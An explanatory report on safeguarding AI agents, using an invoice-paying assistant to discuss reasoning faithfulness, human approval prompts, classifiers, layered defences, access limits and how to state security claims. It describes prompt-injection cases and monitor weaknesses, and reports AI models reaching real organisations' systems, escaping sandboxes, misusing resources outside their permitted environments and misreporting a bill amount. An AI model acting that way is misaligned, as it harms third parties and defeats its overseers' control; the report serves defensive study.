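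Researchers can test for such shortcuts by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. The study shows that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that determined its answer. It doesn't show that 80 per cent of all written reasoning is false, and the models it tested are now old.

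Other tests alter the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments that remove the reasoning or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. Checking that the steps make sense is a weaker test because, as *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) points out, even a fully consistent chain of steps can't be distinguished by observation alone from an explanation produced after the fact.

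*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but that models sometimes keep writing long after settling on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research showing that models that reason before answering are substantially more faithful than those that don't. It adds that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits a key factor.

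For example, the assistant might write "invoice 1042 is still unpaid, so I will pay it" without having looked up the invoice. The bookkeeper could see from its log of tool calls that it never checked the ledger. Reading the written reasoning can still help her, because a mistake sometimes appears there in plain words, but finding no mistake is weak evidence that the payment is right.

### Checks on the result

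Tests with known answers can find any of these errors before the assistant handles real money, provided the test cases include the situations that cause them. The operator could use old invoices whose correct payments are known, and include cases with a missing due date, two suppliers with similar names, and a bank request that times out. Because results vary, the operator has to run each case many times and decide what success rate is good enough. The operator also has to check the known answers. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

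Deterministic calculation prevents the model from making arithmetic mistakes. If ordinary software multiplies 60 boxes by £30, the total will be £1,800 every time. The same software can compare due dates, convert pounds to pence, and reject an invoice whose lines don't add up to its total. But it can't detect whether the model misread the number of boxes or invented a due date, so its results can still be wrong.

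A second model can check things that are hard to express as a rule, such as whether a payment respects the bookkeeper's instruction to hold back a disputed bill. It can also read each invoice independently and flag any amount that differs from the assistant's. Comparing readings works best on errors that vary from run to run. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of reading each invoice correctly, and its errors are independent between runs, the majority answer from three runs is right 97.2 per cent of the time. If it always reads the same nine invoices in ten correctly and always misreads the tenth in the same way, the majority answer is still right only 90 per cent of the time. Two different models may also make the same errors.

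Reconciliation compares what the assistant did with a record that the assistant didn't write. Accountants do this when they match a bank statement against a list of invoices. It finds duplicate payments, missed payments and wrong amounts, and exposes false reports of completion because the bank's record shows which transfers went through. It works whatever caused the error, so the operator doesn't have to predict how the assistant will fail. But it can't find a mistake that is also in the list of invoices, and it can find a lost constraint only if someone recorded that constraint where the check will use it.

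When reconciliation happens also matters. A monthly comparison would find the stationer's extra £640 only after the money had left the account, and the bookkeeper would have to ask for a refund or a credit. The software could prevent the duplicate by checking the bank's record before retrying a timed-out payment, but only if the bank had already recorded the first transfer. In case it hadn't, the software can also give each payment a unique reference and reuse it on every retry. A bank that supports such references will not process the same payment twice.

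## What human approval catches and misses

If the assistant has to ask the bookkeeper before it pays, she can use information the software lacks, such as that the printer's last job was faulty. But her approval shows only that she accepted what was on the screen when she clicked. It protects the company only if the screen is accurate, she understands the consequence and has time to judge it, and the action that runs is exactly the one she approved.

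Approval is also the usual fallback when an agent has to act on what a stranger wrote. Narisetty and colleagues apply a classical integrity rule to agents, under which an agent that has read untrusted data may take a consequential action only with an endorsement from a trusted channel. For the invoice assistant, that endorsement would be the bookkeeper's approval.

The bookkeeper's approval authorizes the payment, but it may not add any new information. If the screen shows only the £2,100 total from the paper supplier's inflated invoice, the bookkeeper is no more able than the assistant to notice that the agreed price was £1,800.

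### What the prompt leaves out

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every detail of a request is acceptable but the action is forbidden. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. An injected instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. Both the tool and the recipient are permitted, so the reviewer could recognise the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

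The researchers tested four ways of displaying such requests on 80 volunteers, 20 for each display. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's stated limits.

| What the display showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
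| Arguments, the user's limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked into a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The benefit of linking the facts is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two displays ranged from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Linking made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, as people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either display.

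Even with the best display, these volunteers approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests, although they had no other task for about 20 minutes and the facts on their screens were correct. A deployed system would also have to find the consequences itself. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to do that detected 89.2 per cent of the violations in a separate test.

Prompts in real products often resemble the first two rows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the user had seen a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

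### Approving a tool and approving a call

Two of Dongol's examples show why the software must tie an approval to one exact action. In Tool Approval, Alice's agent works through her email in a loop. It reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. Her approval unlocks the sending tool for one message, whatever that message contains.

An attacker's email tells the agent to send him private data. If the model obeys after Alice has approved her reply but before the agent has sent it, the injected call uses up her approval and the monitor lets the data out. The monitor then blocks the reply she meant to send.

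In Call Approval, Alice approves the exact arguments of the call, so the monitor blocks an injected message unless it is identical to her reply. Dongol proved that every approved reply is eventually sent and no other message is, if injections trigger calls only to the sending tool and the model doesn't follow them forever.

Call Approval still has a small timing leak. If the private data match the approved reply, the monitor allows the injected call and then blocks the planned one, because the approval covers a single message. The attacker receives the same message whether or not the data match, but it arrives one step earlier if they do. An attacker who can time the agent's steps therefore learns whether the private data match the reply. This means Call Approval is relatively secure against someone who sees only the messages and their order, but not against someone who also sees their timing.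 The leak hardly matters for a long account number, which is very unlikely to match a reply, but it would matter more if the secret were a yes or no.

For the invoice assistant, an exact approval would cover one payment of a stated amount to a stated account for a stated invoice. Requiring one would also have helped with the stationer's duplicate payment, because the retry after the timeout would have needed a second approval.

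Even when an agent runs exactly the command a person approved, the effects may not be the ones the person expected. In *Approval Laundering*, a working draft, Wang (2026) describes a developer who approves a precise command to save some work to a project's history. A script already in the project adds another edited file to what the command saves. This happened in 9 of 20 runs, with no attacker involved, in an environment that Wang had set up to make it possible. Checking that the command matched the approval made almost no difference, because it did match. A bank transfer usually has fewer hidden effects than a command on a developer's computer, so exact approval should work better for payments.

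### How carefully people read

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). On its own, this is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if only three in a hundred deserved to be refused.

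Planting a dangerous command is a more informative test of human approval. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5 per cent did when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

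The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random, so some of the decline could reflect differences between testers with long sessions and testers with short ones.

Developers report similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skim them and 20.6 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because people were reporting on themselves. But 76.6 per cent said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so their attention isn't uniformly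 low.

Older research helps explain these results. People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which is called habituation. Salerno and colleagues cite evidence of this for security warnings. Hossain and colleagues cite a study in which people accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate.

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead someone to accept a wrong proposal or overlook a problem the machine didn't flag. The bias is hard to avoid because relying on the machine is often sensible. If the assistant gets 99 out of 100 payments right, checking them will usually seem like a waste of time, and the bookkeeper will get very little practice at spotting errors. Better displays don't necessarily solve this. Hossain and colleagues cite a study in which an interface that helped people find errors faster also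 gave them more false confidence.

Some approvals that look like mistakes may be what the person wanted. In Yan's study, people who decided on every action approved 40.3 per cent of the actions that went beyond the user's original request. The rate was 88.2 per cent for calling the airport to confirm a flight and 20.6 per cent for publicly posting that the user was travelling. Many people may have approved the call because they liked the idea.

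### Automating the routine approvals

People who tire of approval prompts often turn them off. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, the user had let the agent act without asking. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

In auto mode, Anthropic's alternative to manual approval, Claude Code uses fixed rules to allow low-risk actions, such as reading files, and a classifier to decide on the rest. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), although some other uses still started in manual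 mode.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This makes it hard for the agent, or the sender of an email it has read, to persuade the classifier to allow something. But the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a value or invented it. For example, a classifier of this design would receive the invoice assistant's request to pay £2,100 but couldn't check that amount against the invoice.

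In its first published tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

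Auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did. It stopped 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed. If both had reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have blocked 943, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for auto mode alone.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so part of the gap may come from differences in the users or their work.

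An outside firm found that none of its 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This result is little evidence of how much auto mode helped, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time even when permission checks were bypassed.

All of this is Anthropic's evidence for its own product, and it compares auto mode with typical reviewers, not careful ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It also acknowledges that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually checks every action.

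### Each step, the whole plan, or only what can't be undone

Approving every step gives the person the most chances to intervene, but it can put the important decisions last. If the invoice assistant had to ask before searching the mailbox, opening each of 30 emails and making each of 30 payments, the bookkeeper would see 61 prompts. The first payment prompt would come after 31 requests to do something harmless.

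Approving a plan takes a single decision, and people seem to give it more thought than they give individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they are shown and 3 per cent of individual requests. They may reject a plan because they would prefer a different design, so the higher rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

A plan written before the assistant reads any emails also can't show the amounts. Unless software enforces the plan, the agent can depart from it after the person approves it. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at points during a task to confirming once at the end.

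The third option is to ask for human approval only when an action is serious or hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that always blocks some actions, always allows others and sends the rest to a person, based on how reversible each action is and how much damage it could do. The gate stops safe actions if its categories are too coarse, but overly fine categories are a burden to maintain.

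Asking for approval only before actions that are hard to undo saves attention for the decisions that matter, but it can miss harm that builds up over several steps. In the auditor example, copying the raw rows into a file is easy to undo, so nobody would be asked about it. Sending the file can't be undone, so someone would be asked, but the request would look harmless unless the prompt included the file's history.

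Asking less often may not make people more discerning either. One group in Yan's study received prompts for only ten of the 18 actions, because a model had approved the other eight. Seven of those ten went beyond the user's request, and participants approved 46.1 per cent of them, slightly more than the group that saw all 18. Neither group saw enough prompts to become very tired, so the study doesn't rule out that fewer prompts would help over a long working day.

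The paper supplier's inflated bill falls below the invoice assistant's approval threshold. With a lower threshold, the bookkeeper would see it, along with many correct bills. If the assistant asked only about bills that don't match their purchase orders, it would interrupt her less often, and it could show her the billed and ordered prices side by side.

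## Combining safeguards and limiting the damage

No safeguard described so far stops every harmful action, so operators usually install several. How much this helps depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same messages. Some harmful actions will still get through, so operators also need to limit the damage those actions can do.

### When layers multiply

Suppose a company's agent receives 10,000 hostile messages a year. An injection classifier misses 2 per cent of them, or 200. The model follows 1 per cent of those, so it attempts two harmful tool calls. The policy monitor lets 5 per cent of such calls through, so the company can expect 0.1 harmful actions a year, or one every ten years.

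Now suppose the messages that get past the classifier fool the model half the time. The model attempts 100 harmful calls instead of two, and the monitor allows five. The company can expect a harmful action about every ten weeks, even though the classifier and the monitor perform exactly as before.

In both cases, the model tested on its own would obey 1 per cent of the 10,000 messages. In the bad case, those 100 messages are all among the 200 that the classifier missed. Testing each safeguard separately would give the same rates in both cases, so the operator has to test them together.

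Let $N$ be the number of hostile messages, $M$ the event that the classifier misses a message, $O$ the event that the model obeys it, and $A$ the event that the monitor allows the resulting call. The expected number of harmful actions is

$$E[H] = N \cdot P(M)\cdot P(O \mid M)\cdot P(A \mid M, O).$$

Each probability after the first applies only to what the earlier safeguards let through. Multiplying rates measured separately replaces $P(O \mid M)$ with $P(O)$, which is correct only if the classifier and the model fail independently. Dependence can also reduce the risk, since $P(O \mid M)$ would be zero if the classifier caught every message that would fool the model.

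In Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands, paid testers refused 13.6 per cent of the commands overall, but only six of the 116 that auto mode would have allowed, or about 5 per cent. If the testers and auto mode had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

The formula must be applied to each kind of harm separately. When an approved supplier inflates a bill, the classifier, the list of payees and the payment cap all let the payment through every time, so all three together are no better than one.

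### Why safeguards fail together

An injection classifier and an agent built on the same model family, or trained on the same published attacks, may well have trouble with the same unfamiliar wording. An attacker who keeps rewriting an email until it looks like ordinary business to the classifier may also make it more convincing to the agent.

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can also repeat the agent's mistakes. Anthropic tested several monitors on records of incidents in which Claude models had attacked real systems during evaluations (discussed below). Monitors that read the model's written reasoning would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken claim that its surroundings were simulated misled them. Classifiers designed to detect cyber attacks would have blocked the model's actions.

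Checks that look separate may rely on the same source. If someone updates both the list of payees and the purchase orders from supplier emails, one false email can defeat the checks against both.

Safeguards may also share a configuration. The payment software enforces the invoice assistant's list of payees, payment cap and approval threshold. If the operator later gives the assistant a browser logged in to the bank's website, it can make payments there that bypass all three.

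Even a brief lapse can greatly increase the expected harm. Suppose a faulty update turns off the classifier and the policy monitor in the first example for nine hours a year, about 0.1 per cent of the time. Around ten hostile messages arrive in those hours. If the model obeys 1 per cent of them, the expected number of harmful actions is 0.1, as many as in the rest of the year. Improving the classifier would not prevent any harmful actions during the lapse, because the classifier is off.

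Safeguards are more likely to fail independently if they use different information. If an email fools a model, a second model reading the same email may be fooled by the same wording, but a check that compares an account number with a list doesn't depend on that wording.

### What each limit would save

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The invoice assistant needs to read invoices and make payments, but not to delete email or edit the list of payees. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

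Suppose the company's main account holds £80,000 and its genuine bills come to about £16,000 a month. For each control, the table shows the most money the company could lose if that control were the only limit on payments.

| Only limit in place | Setting | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | The assistant can spend from the main account | £80,000 |
| Least privilege | It can spend only from a separate account, topped up to £20,000 each month | £20,000 between top-ups |
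| Cap on each payment | £5,000 | £80,000, in 16 payments |
| Cap on the total | £20,000 per calendar month | £20,000 a month |
| Short-lived credential | Expires after 15 minutes | £80,000, in one payment |
| Network limit | Connections only to the mail server and the bank | £80,000 |
| Delayed payment | Each payment waits 24 hours | Nothing if someone cancels it in time, otherwise £80,000 |

Only the separate account and the cap on the total reliably limit the loss by themselves, and how well they do so depends on how they are set up. With a calendar-month cap, an attacker could take £20,000 on the last day of one month and another £20,000 the next day. A cap over any 30 days would prevent that. Both limits also have to exceed £16,000 so that the assistant can pay the genuine bills. A thief who acts early in the month can therefore take at least as much as the company normally spends.

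A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it, but fifteen minutes is long enough for one large transfer. Even with the £5,000 cap, a thief making one payment a minute could take £75,000 in that time. A credential that works only for a single approved payment, with the payee and amount fixed, would be almost worthless to him. Expiry alone doesn't help when the agent itself is following an attacker's instructions, because the agent can usually obtain a new credential.

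In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar recommends keeping credentials away from the agent. The agent calls a tool by name, and a separate program adds the credential and passes on the request. If the agent still chooses the web address, it could cause the credential to be sent to an attacker's server, so for the most sensitive systems the separate program should also set the address. This protects the credential, but a misled agent can still misuse the tool.

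Network limits mainly protect data. If the assistant could connect only to the mail server and the bank, it couldn't upload the company's files to an unknown website, but it could email them to anyone. Even if it couldn't send mail, it could leak some information in payment references. At 18 characters per reference and 30 payments a month, it could send at most 540 characters a month, and only to listed suppliers. McKerchar warns that strict lists of permitted addresses make agents less useful, since an agent that does research has to visit sites nobody listed in advance.

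A delayed payment can be cancelled only until the delay ends. If a bookkeeper reviews scheduled payments every Friday, a 24-hour delay lets most of the week's payments go out before she looks. To stop a bad payment reliably, the delay has to be longer than the time between her reviews, and she has to recognise the payment as bad when she sees it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together allow an attacker to steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can use injected text to make it read private data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack. Vendors usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route for sending data out, but they can't do this for a user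 who connects tools from several suppliers.

The trifecta covers only theft of data, and the invoice assistant could pay a thief without revealing anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore uses a broader set of properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

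Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session, unless a person or "another reliable means of validation" supervises it. An email agent could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, by working in a test environment with no sensitive data, or by writing only to trusted recipients.

The invoice assistant needs supervision because it has all three properties. It reads strangers' emails, has access to the company's money and makes payments. Checking each bill against its purchase order might count as validation, although Meta does not specify what would qualify.

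Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the rule but objected to a diagram that marked every pair of properties as "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B also covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

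Ayzenberg answers the objection largely by definition. If an agent thought to have only A and C did serious damage, whatever it damaged was sensitive, so the agent had all three properties. An operator still has to identify the sensitive systems before anything goes wrong.

Ariel Fogel makes a stronger claim, reported in Infosecurity Magazine, that research has already shown attacks working with only two of the properties present. The article doesn't name the research, but an example is easy to construct. An agent with A and B but no tools for acting can still give the bookkeeper a false summary, and she may act on it. Meta excludes this kind of harm from the rule as a lower-consequence outcome. It also excludes the agent's own mistakes, which can happen without untrusted input.

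The restriction to a single session leaves another gap because, as McKerchar points out, a poisoned memory outlasts the session. If an agent reads untrusted mail on Monday, that mail can still influence a session on Tuesday that appears to have no untrusted input.

Still, both rules are useful because an operator can apply them without testing any attacks. The operator can list the agent's tools and check whether they form a path from a stranger's text to private data and out again. If they don't, and the list is complete, an attacker can't steal the data this way, however persuasive the text is.

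### RATION and limits based on past runs

The Rule of Two treats an agent that makes one payment the same as an agent that makes a thousand. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) also limits how much an agent does during a task, an approach called quantitative risk-based access control. In one of the paper's examples, an injected log entry causes an agent to restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline.

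RATION sets limits for a task using the user's request and records of past runs on similar tasks. A language model reads the request and extracts any stated limits, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum for each transfer or a total number of emails. It also assigns the task to a category. RATION then uses past runs in that category to list the permitted tools and set thresholds for three quantities: tool calls, calls that change data or contact outsiders, and tokens used. Each threshold is normally the 95th percentile of past runs.

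Ordinary software then checks every call the agent proposes. Let $q_i$ be the running total of quantity $i$, $\Delta_i$ the amount the call would add, and $\tau_i$ the threshold. The software allows the call if it breaks no stated limit, uses a permitted tool and satisfies

$$q_i + \Delta_i \le \tau_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

If the call breaks a stated limit or uses an unlisted tool, the software blocks it. If it only exceeds a threshold, the software holds it, tells the agent to reread the user's request and raises that threshold by half. The agent can then propose the call again, so the thresholds don't cap what it does. After five holds, a threshold is about 7.6 times its original value, and an injection may already have misled the agent that decides whether to continue. For products with a user present, Du and colleagues suggest asking the user instead.

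The table gives their main results, as shares of runs under attack.

| Benchmark | Attack success, no defence | Attack success with RATION | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed with RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

Most of the improvement came from limits stated in the request, not from the thresholds. On AgentDyn, these limits alone lowered attack success to 9.1 per cent. Adding the list of tools lowered it to 5.9 per cent, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4 per cent. On DTap's telecoms tasks, the thresholds didn't lower attack success.

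The researchers tried adaptive attacks only on the telecoms tasks. An automated attacker that knew how RATION worked, and could learn from up to 200 runs per task, raised attack success from 6.4 to 15.7 per cent. All of its successes relied on altered tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run, a new attack succeeded only 1.2 per cent of the time. In one successful attack, the agent correctly retrieved a bill for $75.89 but told the user it was $80.00. RATION could not catch this because it checks tool calls, not what the agent tells its user.

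A run that exceeds RATION's 95th-percentile threshold is unusual compared with past honest runs, but that doesn't mean it is probably an attack. RATION doesn't estimate how likely harm is or how large it would be. If future tasks resemble past ones, about one honest run in twenty will exceed any given threshold. When a category has fewer than 20 past runs, the threshold is the highest value seen.

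The past runs in these tests came from the same benchmarks and contained no attacks. A company's own records might include unnoticed attacks and might not cover an unusually busy month. Counting also can't detect when one action replaces another, such as when the invoice assistant makes a fraudulent payment in place of a genuine one, because every total stays the same.

In the main tests, one model acted as the agent, sorted the tasks, classified the tools and extracted the limits, so it could have made the same mistake in several places. Using a different model to write the policy changed the attack success rate by at most 0.9 percentage points. This may be because the policy-writing model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions but not the emails or web pages the agent retrieves. So an attacker's text could reach it only through an altered tool description.

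### Isolation as planned and as deployed

Limits like these work only if the running system has them, and that system may differ from the one its operator designed. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had intended the test environments to be sealed, and the prompts stated that the models had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, the models did have access, and neither company knew.

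The models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without them. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

The models' own judgement could have been another layer. In July Anthropic described the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. Anthropic later found that this belief came partly from biased reasoning, and that the models had been reckless. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model's actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The false statement in the prompt may have made the models' reasoning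 worse, so a single error could have weakened both layers.

These incidents are also a warning about the Rule of Two. The test machines had no access to Anthropic's customer data or sensitive internal systems, so an operator might have concluded that property B was absent. But the models gained access to other organisations' sensitive systems during the runs.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close human supervision, with no internet access. Prompts should state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations run in its own sandboxes, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach external systems, but it did find misconfigurations that models had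 used.

A correct configuration can still fail if the software it relies on has a flaw. In the July incident that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

After every update, the invoice assistant's operator could test the deployed limits by attempting a payment to an unlisted account, a payment over the cap and a connection to a forbidden address. If any attempt succeeds, the corresponding limit isn't working, even if it appears in the design documents.

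### What logs and recovery can undo

Anthropic found the three incidents by searching records of 141,006 test runs. The earliest of the three dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. The search missed some relevant records. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering records for an outside investigation. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity.

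A cap of £20,000 a month limits how fast the invoice assistant can lose money, but the company could still lose £60,000 if nobody notices a fraud for three months. Reviewing the log often limits how long the loss can continue. The company can also use the log to identify which payments to dispute and which suppliers to contact.

Logging a payment doesn't recover the money. A listed supplier that received too much will probably give a refund or a credit, but a thief may have emptied his account before the bank acts. The company can restore deleted files if it has a backup that the agent couldn't change. Cancelling a stolen credential prevents further use, but nothing can make information that someone has already copied secret again.

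Removing the cause may also come too late. In one of the incidents Anthropic disclosed, a model published harmful software online. The hosting service's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

Repairing the damage takes more work when the agent has a memory. If an email has put a false price in the invoice assistant's notes, recovering the money doesn't remove that price, and the assistant may approve the next inflated bill. The operator also has to find the note and delete it. Restoring the notes from a backup works only if the backup is older than the email.

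## How to state the limits accurately

An operator who has installed all these safeguards still has to explain to others what the safeguards do. A director, an insurer or a customer may ask whether the invoice assistant is safe, and neither "yes" nor "no" is accurate. The operator can give a useful answer by stating which harm they mean, how sure they are, and what would make the answer out of date.

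### The parts of a claim

If a vendor describes an assistant as "protected against prompt injection", nobody can show that the claim is false, because it doesn't specify an attack, a harm or a product version. A checkable claim has eight parts.

| Part | What it specifies | Example for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The harm in question | A payment to an account outside the approved list |
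| Version and configuration | The model, tools, rules and safeguards in use | Version 3.2, classifier on, no browser |
| Threat model | Who attacks, and with what access | Strangers who can email the company |
| Attempts | How many tries the attacker gets | 20 emails per scenario, each revised after the last one fails |
| Evidence | A proof, a test or a record of past use | 150 test scenarios |
| Uncertainty | The range of true rates that fits the evidence | At most 2 per cent of similar scenarios |
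| Exclusions | Related harms that the claim leaves out | Overpaying a listed supplier |
| Expiry | The date or change that ends the claim | Three months, or the next change of model |

For a guarantee, the number of attempts is unlimited, and the uncertainty is about whether the assumptions hold.

An accurate figure can be misleading if it is reported without the configuration that was tested. Anthropic gave two browser figures for Claude Opus 5, one without safeguards and one with auto mode on. It ran the test in Claude Cowork, which always has at least the probes switched on. Anthropic didn't test Cowork with auto mode off, so neither figure matches that setup. VentureBeat reported that customers who build directly on the model get none of the product's safeguards, and advised buyers to get written confirmation of which figure applies to them.

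The number of attempts matters just as much, since a vendor could truthfully quote very different figures for the same defence. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a method for training agents to resist injection. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in less than half a per cent of attempts against the trained agents. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10 per cent of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks worked on them without the training.

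Claims also become outdated quickly. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and its successor, Opus 5.5, 60 days later. An operator who switched models would have needed new evidence, even if the new model was better on average.

### Prevents, reduces, detects and limits

Most claims about safeguards depend on one verb, and each verb needs its own kind of evidence.

| Verb | Evidence it needs | A claim the invoice assistant's operator could make |
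|---|---|---|
| Prevents | A rule that covers every input, and a check that no action can avoid it | The payment software prevents payments to unlisted accounts |
| Reduces | Rates with and without the safeguard, from the same test | The classifier reduces the share of injected emails that reach the model |
| Detects | The share of cases it misses, its false alarms, and how soon someone acts | Daily reconciliation detects payments that don't match the ledger |
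| Limits | An enforced maximum, the period it covers and the kind of loss | The cap limits payments to £20,000 in any 30 days |

A model's good behaviour can justify writing that a risk is reduced, but not that it is prevented. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for managed agents states that a model's behaviour is not a security control. Anthropic had just published a test called Siren, in which six Claude models did routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Claude Mythos 5 misused resources outside its permitted environment in 25.8 per cent of scenarios. The rate for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 was much lower, between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent, but those models still sometimes did what the sandbox was supposed to prevent.

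Even an accurate claim that a control "prevents" something may cover less than it seems to. Exame reports Anthropic's warning that permission to connect to a website covers anything the agent can do there, not just the operation the agent's owner intended. If a network rule lets an agent connect to a file-sharing site to download a price list, the rule doesn't prevent the agent from uploading the customer database to the same site.

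Anyone who claims that a safeguard reduces attacks should also report how well the agent still works, because switching the agent off would block every attack. In one test that Help Net Security describes, the PromptGuard classifier blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19 per cent of its user's tasks.

It is best to avoid vaguer verbs such as "mitigate", which can mean either reducing a risk or removing it. David C wrote that the risk from an inherently confusable model "can't be mitigated", then advised designers to reduce it, so he evidently meant that they can't eliminate it. "Stop", the verb he told buyers to distrust, is acceptable if its object is narrow enough. A product can stop payments to unlisted accounts, but no vendor has shown that its product stops prompt injection.

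### Zero successes in 129 scenarios

When a test finds no successful attacks, its readers still need to know how high the true rate could be. Let $p$ be the share of scenarios in which an attacker would succeed within ten tries. If the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser test were independent random draws, the chance that none of them broke would be $(1-p)^{129}$. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

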